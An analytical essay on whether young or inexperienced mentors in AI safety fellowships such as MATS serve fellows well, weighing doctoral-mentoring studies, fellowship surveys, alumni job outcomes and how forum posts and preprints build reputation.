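The intervals are very wide, so the effect of postdocs on steady growth could be anything from modest to enormous. According to the abstract, students with active postdocs and senior students were "over 4 times as likely" to improve, but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of students would improve steadily without active postdocs, an odds ratio of 4.20 would raise that to 51%, about two and a half times as many.

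Feldon and colleagues also tested 78 predictors against three outcomes, making 234 associations, of which about 12 would reach the usual significance threshold by chance. They corrected for this, so the four that remained significant are probably not all flukes. However, associations that remain significant after such a correction in a small sample tend to be overestimates. The analysis used 297 students, but more than half of the scores were missing by the fourth year. Two of the four results depend on the roughly 20 students (7%) who made a good move between years 3 and 4.

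Feldon and colleagues conclude that senior peers predict students' skill growth better than faculty mentoring does, but the study gives only weak support for the claim about faculty. It recorded whether the head of the laboratory took part in each activity, and asked about relations with the programme's faculty in general. It did not record how many hours the head spent with the student or how good the advice was. If nearly every head joins laboratory discussions, their participation also varies too little to reveal an effect. And the head usually hires the postdocs and sets the tone of the meetings, so an active postdoc may partly be a sign of a good head.

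Nearly half of the 82 students interviewed described postdocs as valued mentors and teachers. They most often mentioned hands-on instruction, followed by feedback, an example of what an academic career looks like, and personal support. None of this requires decades of experience, so the study suggests that people a few years ahead of a learner can teach research skills well, at least when a more senior scientist is responsible for the group.

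### Who mentors at MATS

An early-career professor has much more experience than the phrase suggests. Hong and colleagues excluded student-advisor pairs in which the advisor received a PhD more than a year after the student started. Even the least experienced advisor in their data was therefore about four years past the PhD when the student graduated, with roughly nine years in research. These advisors were also highly selected, since only about one in eight of the mathematics and computing graduates whom Hong and colleagues tracked got a faculty post within five years.

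This comparison doesn't cover an alignment mentor with three years in research and no doctorate. Even if students do best under advisors within ten years of a PhD, they wouldn't necessarily do better still under someone who never started one. Mentors could become more helpful at first, as they learn how projects fail, and less helpful later, as other duties take up their time, in which case doctoral data would show only the decline.

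It is hard to say how many alignment mentors are this inexperienced. MATS's account of how it chose mentors for winter 2024-25 breaks them down by research area, not by years of experience. Eighty-seven people applied to mentor and together asked for 223 fellows, while MATS planned for about 80. Twelve outside advisors from nonprofits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the applicants from 1 to 10. At least three advisors reviewed every application except one that came in late. MATS generally accepted people who averaged 7 or more, and chose some of those between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research. It ended up with 38 mentors and 77 fellows.

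The process considers mentoring ability as well as research. MATS asked applicants about their mentoring experience, and for returning mentors it used ratings from former fellows and staff. Newcomers have no such ratings, so MATS relies more on what the advisors think of their work. One of the advisors, Marius Hobbhahn, is an example of how quickly people can become senior in this field. He was a MATS fellow himself, and MATS began only in late 2021, so he went from being mentored to judging mentors in about three years.

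Many MATS mentors are new to the programme. In MATS's report for summer 2023, Rocket, Gil and colleagues counted 10 returning mentors out of 15. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that only 7 of the next cohort's 23 mentors were returning. At least 62 of the 100 mentors in summer 2026 had not mentored in winter 2024-25.

In these two early cohorts, fellows rated their mentors about the same in the winter, when most mentors were new (8.1 out of 10 on average), as in the summer (8.0). This is weak evidence that first-time mentors aren't noticeably worse, since the cohorts had different fellows, some new mentors had probably supervised elsewhere, and a fellow can like a mentor without learning much.

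Some winter mentors were still learning to mentor. On average, winter mentors said that taking part had improved their mentoring ability by 18%. Far fewer than expected found that it had advanced their own research agenda, which MATS attributes mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks. A mentor who misjudges what fits into ten weeks can do real harm, because the fellow may not have time for a second project.

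Young professors might do better because they give students more attention, which may or may not be true of young alignment mentors. Young mentors have no tenure deadline pushing them to publish with students, and most have a full-time job elsewhere. In the winter cohort, 95% of mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed progress on their own projects. But the fellows reported communicating with their mentor for a median of two hours a week and an average of three, well above the one hour MATS promises. We don't know whether the younger mentors gave more time than the older ones.

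### Research managers and peers

If postdocs do much of the teaching in a laboratory, a fellowship with an inexperienced or busy mentor needs someone else to do that teaching. MATS has tried to use staff for this. In summer 2023, fellows could choose to see research and productivity coaches. In winter 2023-24, MATS turned the coaches into research managers, who hold regular check-ins about the project itself and pass problems on to the mentor.

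Fellows liked research management. In the winter survey, they rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and the median fellow said they had accomplished 10% more because of it. But the median fellow also reported gaining ten productive hours over the ten weeks, which is only 2.5% of a 400-hour programme. MATS treats these as much the same question, so the difference between the answers leaves the size of the benefit unclear. The answers are self-reports from 2023 and early 2024, and there was no comparison group without staff support.

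The surveys are more informative about the kind of help fellows received. Fellows mentioned accountability, planning, career advice, emotional support and someone safe to talk to. The last matters because fellows may hide problems from a mentor who will decide whether to recommend them for an extension. All the mentors who answered said they could have provided some of this help, but 57% said they probably would not have found the time.

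That overlaps with only part of what biology students got from postdocs. Students mentioned hands-on instruction most often, and MATS identified this as the gap in its own support in 2023. Its coaches did not formally help with debugging code or explain technical tools, and mentors did so only sometimes. Of the winter mentors who had a research manager, 40% suggested that the manager could have more research experience. This can be an issue because some managers' backgrounds, though useful, differ from a postdoc's. According to MATS's staff biographies, one research manager was previously a software engineer and productivity coach, and another spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team.

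MATS responded to the criticism by saying that research experience would be a key factor in hiring managers for summer 2024. In its report on the spring 2024 extension, MATS also said it was considering more help with writing papers. Managers with research experience could do more of what postdocs do, although a postdoc also works on the same kind of experiment every day and is often in the room when something breaks.

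Other fellows may be better placed to do that. In the winter cohort, 38% of fellows named mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and about 31% named their peers. One fellow with a distant mentor got enough guidance from another fellow and the research manager. Another learned a great deal of machine learning engineering from the mentor's collaborator, whose role was much like a postdoc's.

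Peers in a cohort all start at the same time, while the senior students in Feldon's study had been in the laboratory for years. Some fellows arrive with a doctorate or years of engineering experience and can teach the others. Fellows on an extension would be a closer match, since they have just finished the stage the newcomers are in. In the winter round, though, the main programme ran in Berkeley, and 56% of the fellows who stayed on moved to an office in London. Seating extension fellows beside new ones would be an easy way to give newcomers something like a laboratory's senior students. Fellowships could check whether it works by scoring fellows' writing blind, as Feldon and colleagues did.

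### Judgement that nobody has had time to test

A mentor can be attentive, technically skilled and supported by good staff, and still point fellows at the wrong problems. Judging which problems are worth working on takes time to learn. A mentor three years into research may have seen only a handful of projects through to publication, and hardly any through to the point where others either build on the work or abandon it. This judgement is harder to learn in alignment, because some of the research concerns AI systems more capable than those available to test. A mentor may therefore sound confident about which directions matter before any results could have shown whether they were right.

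Hong and colleagues come closest to testing whether older advisors pass on better judgement. They used a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. During the doctorate, late-career advisors' students scored 0.006 higher than early-career advisors' students (0.003 to 0.010), on a scale where the advisors averaged about 0.45. After graduation, this advantage appeared only among students with high scores, while early-career advisors' students did better among those with low scores. The overall difference became insignificant after adjustment for the advisor's own disruption score, so students' scores seem to depend on whether the advisor does disruptive work, with age adding little. A disruptive paper isn't necessarily good, so this is a poor test of judgement, but it offers little support for the view that judgement comes with seniority.

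Alignment also has few people with decades of judgement to pass on. The alternative to a young alignment researcher is often an older researcher from a neighbouring field, who may have formed their instincts on systems that worked quite differently. An experienced machine learning professor will be better at spotting a flawed experiment, but it is much less clear that they will be better at choosing an alignment problem. A young researcher who works with the latest models every day may know more about what is now feasible.

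A fellow can also benefit from a mentor's judgement without acquiring it. One fellow from summer 2023 said they would have worked on far less promising things without the mentor's research taste. That helps the current project, but the fellow still has to choose the next one alone. Fellows in the winter cohort rated their own research taste 1.35 points higher on a ten-point scale by the end, a smaller gain than the 1.93 points for their knowledge of the field. Mentors rated their fellows' taste at 7.2 out of 10 on average. Neither rating shows whether fellows acquired good judgement, because a fellow who had absorbed a mentor's mistaken view of what matters would also feel more confident and impress the mentor.

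Such mistakes could spread through the way MATS selects people. Advisors choose mentors, mentors choose fellows, and fellows often choose projects within the mentor's area. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". If the advisors share a blind spot, everyone further down may inherit it and pass it on if they later become mentors. MATS accepts some lower-rated mentors partly to counter bias among its advisors. A shared blind spot could have a large effect because the field is small. Rocket and colleagues compare a cohort of about 60 fellows with roughly 500 technical researchers in the whole field at the time.

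Programmes could give each fellow a second opinion. Hong and colleagues recommend pairing junior and senior advisors, and some evidence supports having more than one. Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck (2020), in *A genealogical approach to academic success*, studied over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related fields, and found that people with several doctoral supervisors went on to supervise more students themselves. When the supervisors worked on very different topics, their students were more likely to supervise many students and also more likely to supervise none. This evidence is limited because it relies on the same imperfect measure that Malmgren and colleagues used, and because departments may give extra supervisors to their most promising students.

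In a fellowship, the senior partner wouldn't need to attend every week. A young mentor could handle the daily questions, and the senior partner could review the choice of project in the second week, when it is still easy to change. That choice is where a young mentor is most likely to lack experience.

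## Do the benefits depend on an academic career?

In Hong and colleagues' study, students of newer professors got more faculty posts, but the study counted only posts at American research universities. A student who turned one down to join an AI company was recorded the same way as a student who gave up research. The other large studies have much the same problem because they count prizes, citations, papers and trainees. Few people outside universities train researchers in a way that an academic genealogy would record, and a scientist whose employer keeps results private would appear to have produced nothing.

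Most people with science PhDs don't have the kind of academic job that these studies measure as an outcome. *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development* (Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis et al., 2021) cites estimates from two US funding agencies that fewer than 25% hold tenured or tenure-track posts. In biomedicine, nearly all the growth in graduates' employment over the past 50 years has been in industry.

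Counting only academic jobs can change which mentor looks better. Suppose two advisors each train 100 students. Of the first advisor's students, 20 become professors, 60 do research in companies or nonprofits, and 20 leave research. Of the second's, 30 become professors, 30 do research elsewhere, and 40 leave. The second advisor would look better in a study of faculty posts (30 to 20), but the first would in a study of everyone still doing research (80 to 60). The latter result is more relevant to a fellowship whose fellows mostly want jobs at companies and nonprofits. Even if the faculty comparison had no selection effects, it could lead the fellowship's organisers to copy the wrong advisor.

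Some doctoral findings depend less on an academic career than others. Feldon and colleagues scored students' research writing during their doctorates, so the results don't depend on where the students worked afterwards. Election to the National Academy of Sciences depends on an academic career most, and a mentor's standing with the academy's members may not help a fellow at all when applying to a security nonprofit.

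### Career training during a doctorate

Brandt and colleagues studied doctoral students who were preparing for non-academic careers. The US National Institutes of Health had paid 17 institutions to offer biomedical trainees career panels, workshops, site visits and internships. Some faculty worried that these activities would take students away from the laboratory, so ten of the institutions pooled their records to check whether they did.

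Among 1,742 students, participants finished their degrees 1.6 months sooner than non-participants (95% interval: 3.7 months sooner to half a month later). Among the 1,698 in the publication analysis, participants wrote 0.09 fewer papers (0.65 fewer to 0.48 more). Heavy participation wasn't associated with a longer degree either. Some of the universities also had records on internships, which take far more time than a workshop. Brandt and colleagues found no sign that interns published less or graduated later.

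Students chose whether to take part and had to compete for the internships. Those who were ahead with their thesis may have been more willing to sign up. If so, the training could have slowed them down a little without this showing in the figures, though a large delay looks unlikely.

The study is less useful on mentoring. It didn't compare advisors or follow students past graduation, so it doesn't show whether a good advisor helps someone who leaves academia, or even whether the career training got anyone a job. But it does undermine the assumption that a programme must choose between producing research and preparing people for work outside universities.

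Brandt and colleagues also mention that many faculty recognise how little they know about careers outside the university. Alignment mentors often work at the organisations their fellows hope to join, so a fellow probably gets better information about non-academic careers than a doctoral student does.

### Where fellows go

MATS had trained 446 fellows when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. It told applicants that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10% had co-founded startups in the field. LASR Labs says that 90% of its alumni went into AI safety or security, and that many kept working with their supervisors. The Astra Fellowship pairs fellows with senior mentors for about six months, and over 80% of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*.

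Anthropic reports a narrower measure for its Fellows Program, the share of fellows it hires. According to its call for applicants to the January cohort, more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on safety. Anthropic has also published the share of earlier fellows who received job offers, which some presumably declined. The figure was over 40% in one advertisement and 25 to 50% in a later one.

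An outsider's estimate is close to MATS's own figure. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships and estimated that about 80% were working in AI safety. Clay calls this figure directional. He produced it quickly, partly with AI tools, and judged by eye whether each person's work counted. The sample includes people who were still in a fellowship, which raises the figure. It also leaves out anyone who didn't list the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who have left the field have less reason to list it.

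About 11% of the people in Clay's data went on to another fellowship. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, another research fellowship. A second fellowship may be a sensible way to finish changing careers, but a programme that counts it as employment in AI safety overstates its results. Clay also estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Whether they count as successes depends on one's view of the companies.

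Older MATS surveys are more detailed and less favourable. In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of those, 78% said they were doing alignment research. That figure combines 49% who were working or interning on alignment or control with 29% who were doing independent research, which can mean relying on a series of short grants. Because more than half of the alumni didn't reply, the true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of them were doing alignment research, to about 90%, if all of them were.

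Later that year, MATS followed up 18 of the 36 fellows from its spring 2024 extension, about five months after it ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety and three had no job. Most fellows in that extension had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of any of them succeeding. This was one small cohort two years ago, before the Anthropic programme existed, so it's poor evidence about the chances of a fellow who finishes now. It still helps balance the recruitment pages, because MATS sought out people who were stuck.

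None of these programmes gives a figure for similar people who didn't attend. Some rejected applicants will enter the field by another route. An 80% employment rate means the programme added 30 percentage points if 50% of equally strong applicants would have entered the field without a place, but five points if 75% would have. Clay leaves open how much the programmes add and says that several people who run fellowships badly want to know.

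### One job, three explanations

Suppose a physicist who can program but has never worked on AI spends four months in a company's fellowship. She writes a paper with her mentor, and the company then hires her. The programme will count her as a success, and she may well agree. At least three things could explain why the company hired her.

She may have learned something. When she arrived, she didn't know how to tell whether a language model was lying or had just made a mistake, and her mentor taught her to design an experiment that separates the two. The company hired her because she could do work she couldn't do before.

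Alternatively, she may already have been able to do the job, but nothing on her CV showed it. In that case, the programme certified her ability, since four months of daily work gave the company much better information than an interview would have. Economists have long had the same debate about degrees, which may teach useful skills or may just identify people who were already able.

Alternatively, the mentor's recommendation may have gotten the physicist an interview. The hiring manager had two hundred applications and would have read a trusted colleague's message first. Another physicist with the same skills but a less well-connected mentor might never have gotten an interview.

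Certification and recommendation are hard to separate here because the mentor is also the person who watched her work. They differ in whether the praise depended on what she did. The mentor's name got her the job if a weaker fellow would have received the same message and the same job. But if the mentor would have kept quiet about a weaker fellow, the company learned something true about her from the message.

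The three are worth different amounts to a funder. If she learned to do research, the field has gained a researcher. Certification puts an existing researcher into a suitable job, perhaps a year or two earlier than she would have found one otherwise. A recommendation that carries no information may only have led to one candidate getting the job instead of another who was just as good.

The people who run fellowships claim both that fellows learn from them and that they certify fellows' ability. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that hiring managers tell him they have money and vacancies but candidates fall below their bar. MATS tries to bring people up to that bar, which is a claim about learning. He also said that MATS gives fellows credibility through a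 demanding selection process, a paper and a reference from a senior researcher. He thinks the programme's main job with a few exceptional fellows is to get out of their way, which suggests that it teaches them little. LASR Labs and Anthropic also describe benefits closer to certification. LASR Labs promises participants "evidence that you can do research", and Anthropic tells applicants that strong performance may show that a fellow would fit in at the company.

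Several kinds of evidence would help to tell the explanations apart, because each one predicts something different.

| If the job came mostly from | A work test marked without names, before and after | Employers who have never heard of the mentor | Someone who won a place but couldn't attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Score rises | Also make more offers, if they test candidates' work | Does worse than fellows |
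| Certification | Score is already high at the start | Make more offers only if they trust the programme or the paper | Does nearly as well, if winning a place is the credential |
| Recommendation | Score barely changes | Make no more offers than before | Does worse than fellows |

The last column can't distinguish the effect of learning from the effect of a recommendation, so an organiser would need at least one of the other two columns as well. Its interpretation also depends on whether employers are impressed by admission to the programme or by the four months of work. If it's the work, someone who couldn't attend also misses the chance to impress them.

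The explanations can also be true together, in a way that makes it impossible to divide the credit between them. Suppose our physicist's chance of an offer would be 5% with neither new skills nor a reference, 10% with either one alone, and 40% with both. If we add the skills first, they raise the chance by 5 percentage points and the reference raises it by another 30. If we add the reference first, it adds 5 points and the skills add 30. Kidd describes roughly this situation, in which a candidate needs technical ability, a visible piece of research and references from people the employer trusts. There may therefore be no answer to what share of a job came from learning. It is more useful for an organiser to ask how fellows' job prospects would change if the programme dropped one ingredient, say by having someone other than the mentor write the reference.

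### What alumni credit

In MATS's 2024 survey, alumni reported how the programme had helped them in hiring rounds. The most common answer was improved research or technical skills (49%), followed by career capital that employers could recognise (38%). Eight percent said MATS had made no contribution. One person credited both the skills they built (learning) and the workshop paper they wrote (certification).

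A few alumni thought they had learned less than they would have elsewhere. One had left a job as a machine learning engineer and suspected that staying would have made them a better engineer, because the technical problems there were harder. Another would have spent more time learning to code. People with good jobs can learn quite a lot at work in the three months that a fellowship takes.

Many alumni also reported making contacts. In the same survey, 63% had met a research collaborator through MATS and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. One alum doubted they would have been as committed to a career in AI safety without the people they met. Another left feeling they had no place in the field and became less involved. Satisfied graduates are more likely to fill in a programme's survey, so negative experiences may be more common than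 they appear.

Alumni who founded organisations made some of the strongest claims. According to one reply, Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. The founders of Cadenza Labs thought their organisation would probably not have existed in any form either. Timaeus replied more cautiously that its research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but that MATS had brought it forward by more than a year. The physicist's three explanations don't quite fit these cases because no employer hires a founder, although funders still have to decide whom to trust. None of the doctoral studies measures an outcome that resembles starting a research organisation.

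Newer figures come from *MATS fellow selection*, a set of analyses on a public web page dated 10 May 2026, but their origin is unclear. The page has no named author. It reads like a working document for planning MATS's autumn admissions and draws on application records that outsiders wouldn't normally have, but MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly. One of its pages, *Where do MATS alumni go?*, covers an opt-in survey from the third quarter of 2025 and lists what respondents thought MATS had done for them. The analysis used 106 of the 123 respondents.

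| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Research or technical skill | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional contacts | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The written summary below the table contradicts it. According to the summary, contacts and a stronger CV dominate the list and alumni name skill less often, but skill is at the top of the table. A companion page repeats the mistake with the phrase "not direct skill development". CVs, contacts and references together have 75 mentions, more than skill, and the summary could have meant this. But that compares three items with one, and some people probably ticked several.

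Other figures on the page also seem doubtful. The page reports that between 50% and 100% of respondents in every cohort work at a leading AI company. In the most recent cohort that share is 100%, and 94% also work at an AI safety organisation. Some companies could count as both, but these numbers are very hard to reconcile with anything else known about where fellows go.

The order in the table matches the 2024 survey, with skill slightly ahead of credentials. But even two sound surveys would be weak evidence about why employers hired anyone. A fellow can notice that an interview went better than it would have a year earlier, but usually can't see why the employer picked their CV or what the mentor wrote in a private message. People also like to think that they got a job because they are good at it. Alumni therefore probably overstate how much learning helped them get hired and understate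 how much recommendations did, though nobody has checked by asking the employers.

### When the employers know the mentor

A mentor's reputation could help a fellow a lot even if the fellow never applies to a university. Alignment has few employers, and many mentors work for one of them. A fellow's mentor may therefore work near the person who is hiring, whereas a doctoral student's letter may go to a committee that knows the advisor only by name. Fellows also tend to have fewer formal credentials, so a trusted researcher's opinion has to make up for a lot. Kidd said that about 15% of MATS fellows already have a PhD and about 20% have no bachelor's degree. He also thinks that it is very hard to get ahead without such references. He runs a programme that supplies them, but he talks to many of the people who hire, and his account is plausible.

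In the unsigned analysis, references from AI safety organisations were the best type of reference for predicting which applicants mentors would rank. They were only modestly related to mentors' later ratings of the people admitted, and most of that relationship disappeared once the analysis accounted for the rest of the application. If that is right, references do more to get someone chosen than to show how well they will do. But mentors rated only the applicants they had admitted, who nearly all looked strong on paper, and this makes any predictor look weaker than it is. The sample for this result was also small.

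So a mentor's reputation may well help fellows get jobs, possibly more than it helps new PhDs. But this benefits the field only if it improves the research. When two equally good candidates compete for one position, a mentor's connections affect who gets it but don't add to the field's output.

It would be different if employers were leaving positions empty. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and that FAR AI, a nonprofit, was doubling, while both kinds of employer struggled to find people good enough to justify the time it takes to manage them. With an accurate reference, an employer can then fill a job that would otherwise have stayed vacant. Mentors in a small field have some reason to be honest, because a mentor who oversells one fellow will have to recommend the next one to the same few employers.

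A small field also makes it harder to find out whether a mentor's recommendation was honest. When a fellow joins the mentor's own team, the mentor may also assign their projects, coauthor their papers and decide whether they get promoted. A good performance review two years later would then reflect the same person's judgment, so it wouldn't independently confirm the recommendation. Someone outside the team would have to judge the work, preferably without knowing whose fellow had done it.

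## What changes when the output is a forum post or a preprint?

Alignment fellows can post research online without waiting for peer review, and its first critics may be forum readers who know the mentor. A mentor's name may therefore help a fellow in different ways than it helps a doctoral student, and the help is harder to measure.

### What fellows publish

Fellows write many conventional papers. When MATS advertised its summer 2026 programme, its 446 fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers, with over 7,400 citations and an organisation-wide h-index of 37. If the totals were exactly 150 and 7,400, the average paper had about 49 citations. Most had fewer, because an h-index of 37 means the 113 papers outside the top 37 had at most 37 citations each. Those papers had at most 4,181 citations in total, so the top 37 averaged at least 87.

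Nobody seems to have published a count of how fellows' work divides between forum posts, preprints and conference papers. The categories also overlap. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* is listed on LessWrong's *MATS Program* page as a post, a nine-minute read that links to a preprint. It is apparently also the debate paper that MATS lists among its fellows' achievements. That paper won a best-paper award at ICML 2024, a leading machine learning conference. Counting the posts tagged *MATS Program* wouldn't show how the work divides, because the tag also covers job adverts and calls for applicants.

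Some posts are as long as papers. LessWrong estimates that *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (April 2024) takes 45 minutes to read. For theoretical work, MATS accepts technical reports and conceptual write-ups as well as papers and formal results.

Fellows who stay for an extension have a better chance of submitting a paper for peer review. In 2024, the deadlines for NeurIPS and for an interpretability workshop at ICML both fell in late May, during the extension. MATS describes such deadlines as important milestones. A fellow who left after the ten-week main programme would have had to finish the paper without the programme's support.

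### How a post reaches readers

Anyone can open a LessWrong account and post, though moderators check newcomers' first contributions. The Alignment Forum is a smaller site only for alignment research. According to its *Welcome and FAQ*, everything posted there also appears on LessWrong automatically. Alignment Forum members can promote LessWrong posts to the Forum, and non-members can't post there without review.

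About 50 to 100 people can post without review and promote other people's work, according to the Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?* That number may be out of date, because the page still lists the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, as a supporter of alignment research.

Unlike a referee, an Alignment Forum member can promote a post without checking the experiment or writing a report on it. Readers then vote, and the votes add up to a score called karma. LessWrong shows two karma scores for each author, one for both sites combined and one for the Alignment Forum alone.

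Becoming a member of the Alignment Forum depends partly on being known. In the LessWrong discussion *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a person who had approved applications said applicants usually got in by writing good LessWrong comments that members promoted, attending certain events, or being "someone whose name I recognize" for good alignment work. In another discussion, *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, someone complained that the process isn't public and probably misses people who deserve to join. Someone replied that almost every researcher consulted when the forum began had refused to take part in an open one because they expected the quality to be low.

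A mentor who belongs to the Alignment Forum can put a fellow's post in front of the people the fellow most wants to reach. This is a little like writing a recommendation letter, except that everyone can read the work.

### Returning to the same journal

In *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018) studied whether scientists can publish in a journal such as *Nature* without having published there before. They used 6.1 million papers from 386 journals between 1960 and 2012. They treated each paper's last author as the senior author and classified that person as "new" if they had never published in that journal, "chaperoned" if they had published there only in a junior position, and "established" if they had been a last author there before.

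For each journal, Sekara and colleagues divided the number of chaperoned senior authors by the number of new ones. People in fields with large teams have more chances to appear as junior authors, which raises this ratio. To correct for that, they shuffled the order of names on every paper, recalculated the ratio, and divided the real ratio by the shuffled one. A result above 1 means that more of the journal's senior authors had started there as juniors than chance would produce.

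| Field | Average chaperone effect |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.73 |
| Physics | 0.91 |
| Chemistry | 1.01 |
| Medicine | 1.21 |
| Biology | 1.41 |
| Interdisciplinary journals, such as *Nature* | 1.68 |

In *Nature*, the chance of moving up to last author rose from 10% after one junior paper to nearly 20% after four. In *Physical Review D*, a specialist physics journal, the chance was 25% regardless of how many junior papers someone had.

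This is weaker evidence for borrowed reputation than the word "chaperone" suggests. The measure doesn't account for whether the senior author on someone's first paper had any experience with the journal. Someone with four *Nature* papers probably also works in an excellent laboratory and may be an excellent scientist. Sekara and colleagues had no data on rejected papers and acknowledge that good protégés tend to find good mentors.

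Their own explanation is mostly that a junior author learns how to frame a result for the journal, write the cover letter and deal with the editors. Reputation may play a part too. Neveu, Neveu and Ceruti (2025), in *Reputation shortcoming in academic publishing*, studied three decades of papers in 33 *Nature* journals and found that reputation was tied to publication at the level of individual editors. They counted papers by an editor's former coauthors and by people who had published in *Nature* journals before. Both explanations depend on an editor who decides what to publish, and a fellow posting on LessWrong doesn't have to persuade one. NeurIPS reviewers don't see the authors' names, although they may have seen the preprint.

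One result could carry over more easily because it concerns what happened after publication. Papers in *Nature* by new senior authors got about half as many citations in five years as papers by chaperoned or established ones. Experienced authors may write better papers for that journal, but readers may also pay more attention to names they know. Forum readers could do the same.

### An early paper with a top scientist

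In *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers*, Li, Aste and colleagues (2019) studied whether writing even one early paper with a top scientist helps a researcher's career. They followed 22,601 researchers in cell biology, chemistry, neuroscience and physics who began publishing between 1980 and 1998. They counted a paper as early if it came out in a researcher's first three years of publishing, and defined top scientists as the 5% most cited in their discipline in a given year.

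Times Higher Education reports that 19.1% of researchers with no top coauthor early in their careers had become top scientists twenty years into those careers, compared with 32.5% of those with one top coauthor and 45.3% of those with more than one. The difference also appeared among researchers who were outside the top tenth in papers, citations and institutional prestige early on, where the shares were 15.7% without a top coauthor and 27.2% with one or more.

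Li and colleagues then matched 4,875 pairs of researchers with no more than ten citations each in their first three years. The two researchers in a pair had similar institutions, numbers of papers and citations in those years, but only one had a top coauthor. From year 4 to year 20, not counting citations to their early papers, the researchers with a top coauthor received between 15% (neuroscience) and 38% (physics) more citations than their matches.

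The effect of a top coauthor on becoming a top scientist looks much smaller after adjustment. Among the researchers who had not stood out early, the rise from 15.7% to 27.2% doubles the odds. In regressions on each whole discipline that controlled for early papers, citations and prestige, a top coauthor raised the odds by only 14 to 19%. A 15% increase in the odds would turn a 20% chance into about 22%.

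Even that may be a selection effect. Li and colleagues say they can't rule out that top scientists attract the best students, though they think the collaboration itself is the more likely cause. The study included only scientists with careers of at least 20 years and at least ten papers, so it can't show whether a famous coauthor helps anyone stay in research.

Li and colleagues' finding about early coauthorship with top scientists depends less on journals as gatekeepers than the chaperone effect does. They used journal records, but the advantage they measured came from citations, and people cite preprints and posts too. Researchers with a top coauthor early on also wrote with top scientists more often later, so contacts could explain part of the advantage. In alignment, the coauthor whose name helps may have few citations, because a mentor three years into research can already be familiar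 to nearly everyone who reads the Alignment Forum.

### Does open posting loosen the mentor's hold?

A doctoral student usually needs the advisor's agreement before sending a joint paper to a journal. A fellow with a LessWrong account can post a result without anyone's help, and strangers can point out its mistakes the same day. If the post is good, readers may learn the fellow's name without having heard of the mentor. Open posting could therefore make a mentor's reputation less important.

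The lack of peer review could also make the mentor more important. A reader choosing among a hundred new posts, with no journal's acceptance to go by, may pick the ones with a familiar name on them. Peer review guarantees a paper at least a few expert readers. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) presents evidence that peer review spreads new ideas as well as checking them, since journals send out millions of review invitations each year. Nobody has to read a forum post, so a fellow without referees may depend more on the mentor to find readers.

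No study seems to have tested which of these effects is larger on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and we can't tell from karma scores alone. *Steering GPT-2-XL by adding an activation vector* has 442 points, far more than most posts with the MATS tag, but readers may have upvoted it for the result or for the people behind it.

The evidence is better on access to preprint servers, where mentors have recently gained more control. arXiv, where many machine learning papers first appear, used to let newcomers post if they had an email address from a reputable institution. Since 21 January 2026, first-time posters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026). arXiv introduced the rule to stop a growing number of fraudulent submissions.

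Wang (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of Gatekeeping in Open Science*, found that first-time submitters fell relative to all submissions after the change, by about 13% overall and by 21% in computer science (roughly 13 to 29%, from the published standard error). Some of the missing newcomers were presumably the frauds the rule was meant to stop, and the study can't separate them from honest outsiders. Wang checked only biology for authors who might have moved to another server.

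Wang also concludes that the rule did most harm in fields where researchers have few coauthors, which would suggest that connections decide who gets in. The results by field don't support this well. Economists average 2.8 coauthors each and mathematicians 2.4, yet newcomers fell by 49% in economics and by a statistically insignificant 6% in mathematics. Researchers in quantitative biology and computer science average almost the same number of coauthors (about 14), but the fall in quantitative biology was more than twice as large.

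The new rule is a small obstacle for most fellows, because a mentor who already posts in the right section can endorse the fellow or upload their joint paper. An independent researcher with no such contact has to persuade a stranger. The rule therefore makes a fellowship more valuable for getting a first preprint online. This advantage should disappear after one paper, since people who have already posted in a section don't need another endorsement there.

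Conceptual work faces a further restriction on arXiv. According to HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications*, the computer science section used to accept review articles and position papers at moderators' discretion, but since late 2025 it has expected them to pass peer review first. A fellow whose project is an argument about alignment strategy may find it much easier to post on a forum.

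### What the records miss

A fellow whose best work was a long LessWrong post would appear in Li and colleagues' data as someone who had published nothing. They took their papers from selected journals, including nine physics journals from one publisher and 42 chemistry journals from another. Forum posts cite each other with links, which journal citation databases don't count. Some of the most useful contributions on a forum are comments, such as one that finds the flaw in an experiment, and the commenter may get a line of thanks or no credit.

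Adding forum posts to the database would create the opposite problem, because it could count the same research twice. LessWrong's *SERI MATS* page lists a September 2023 LessWrong post called *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*. MATS's own research page lists the corresponding paper, which has "Features" in its title instead of "Directions". A program that matched exact titles would treat the post and the paper as separate works.

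It can also be hard to tell which cohort produced a paper. MATS credits the prizewinning debate paper to its summer 2024 fellows, but the forum post about it dates from February of that year, before their programme began. The fellows may have done the work earlier, or joined the project late.

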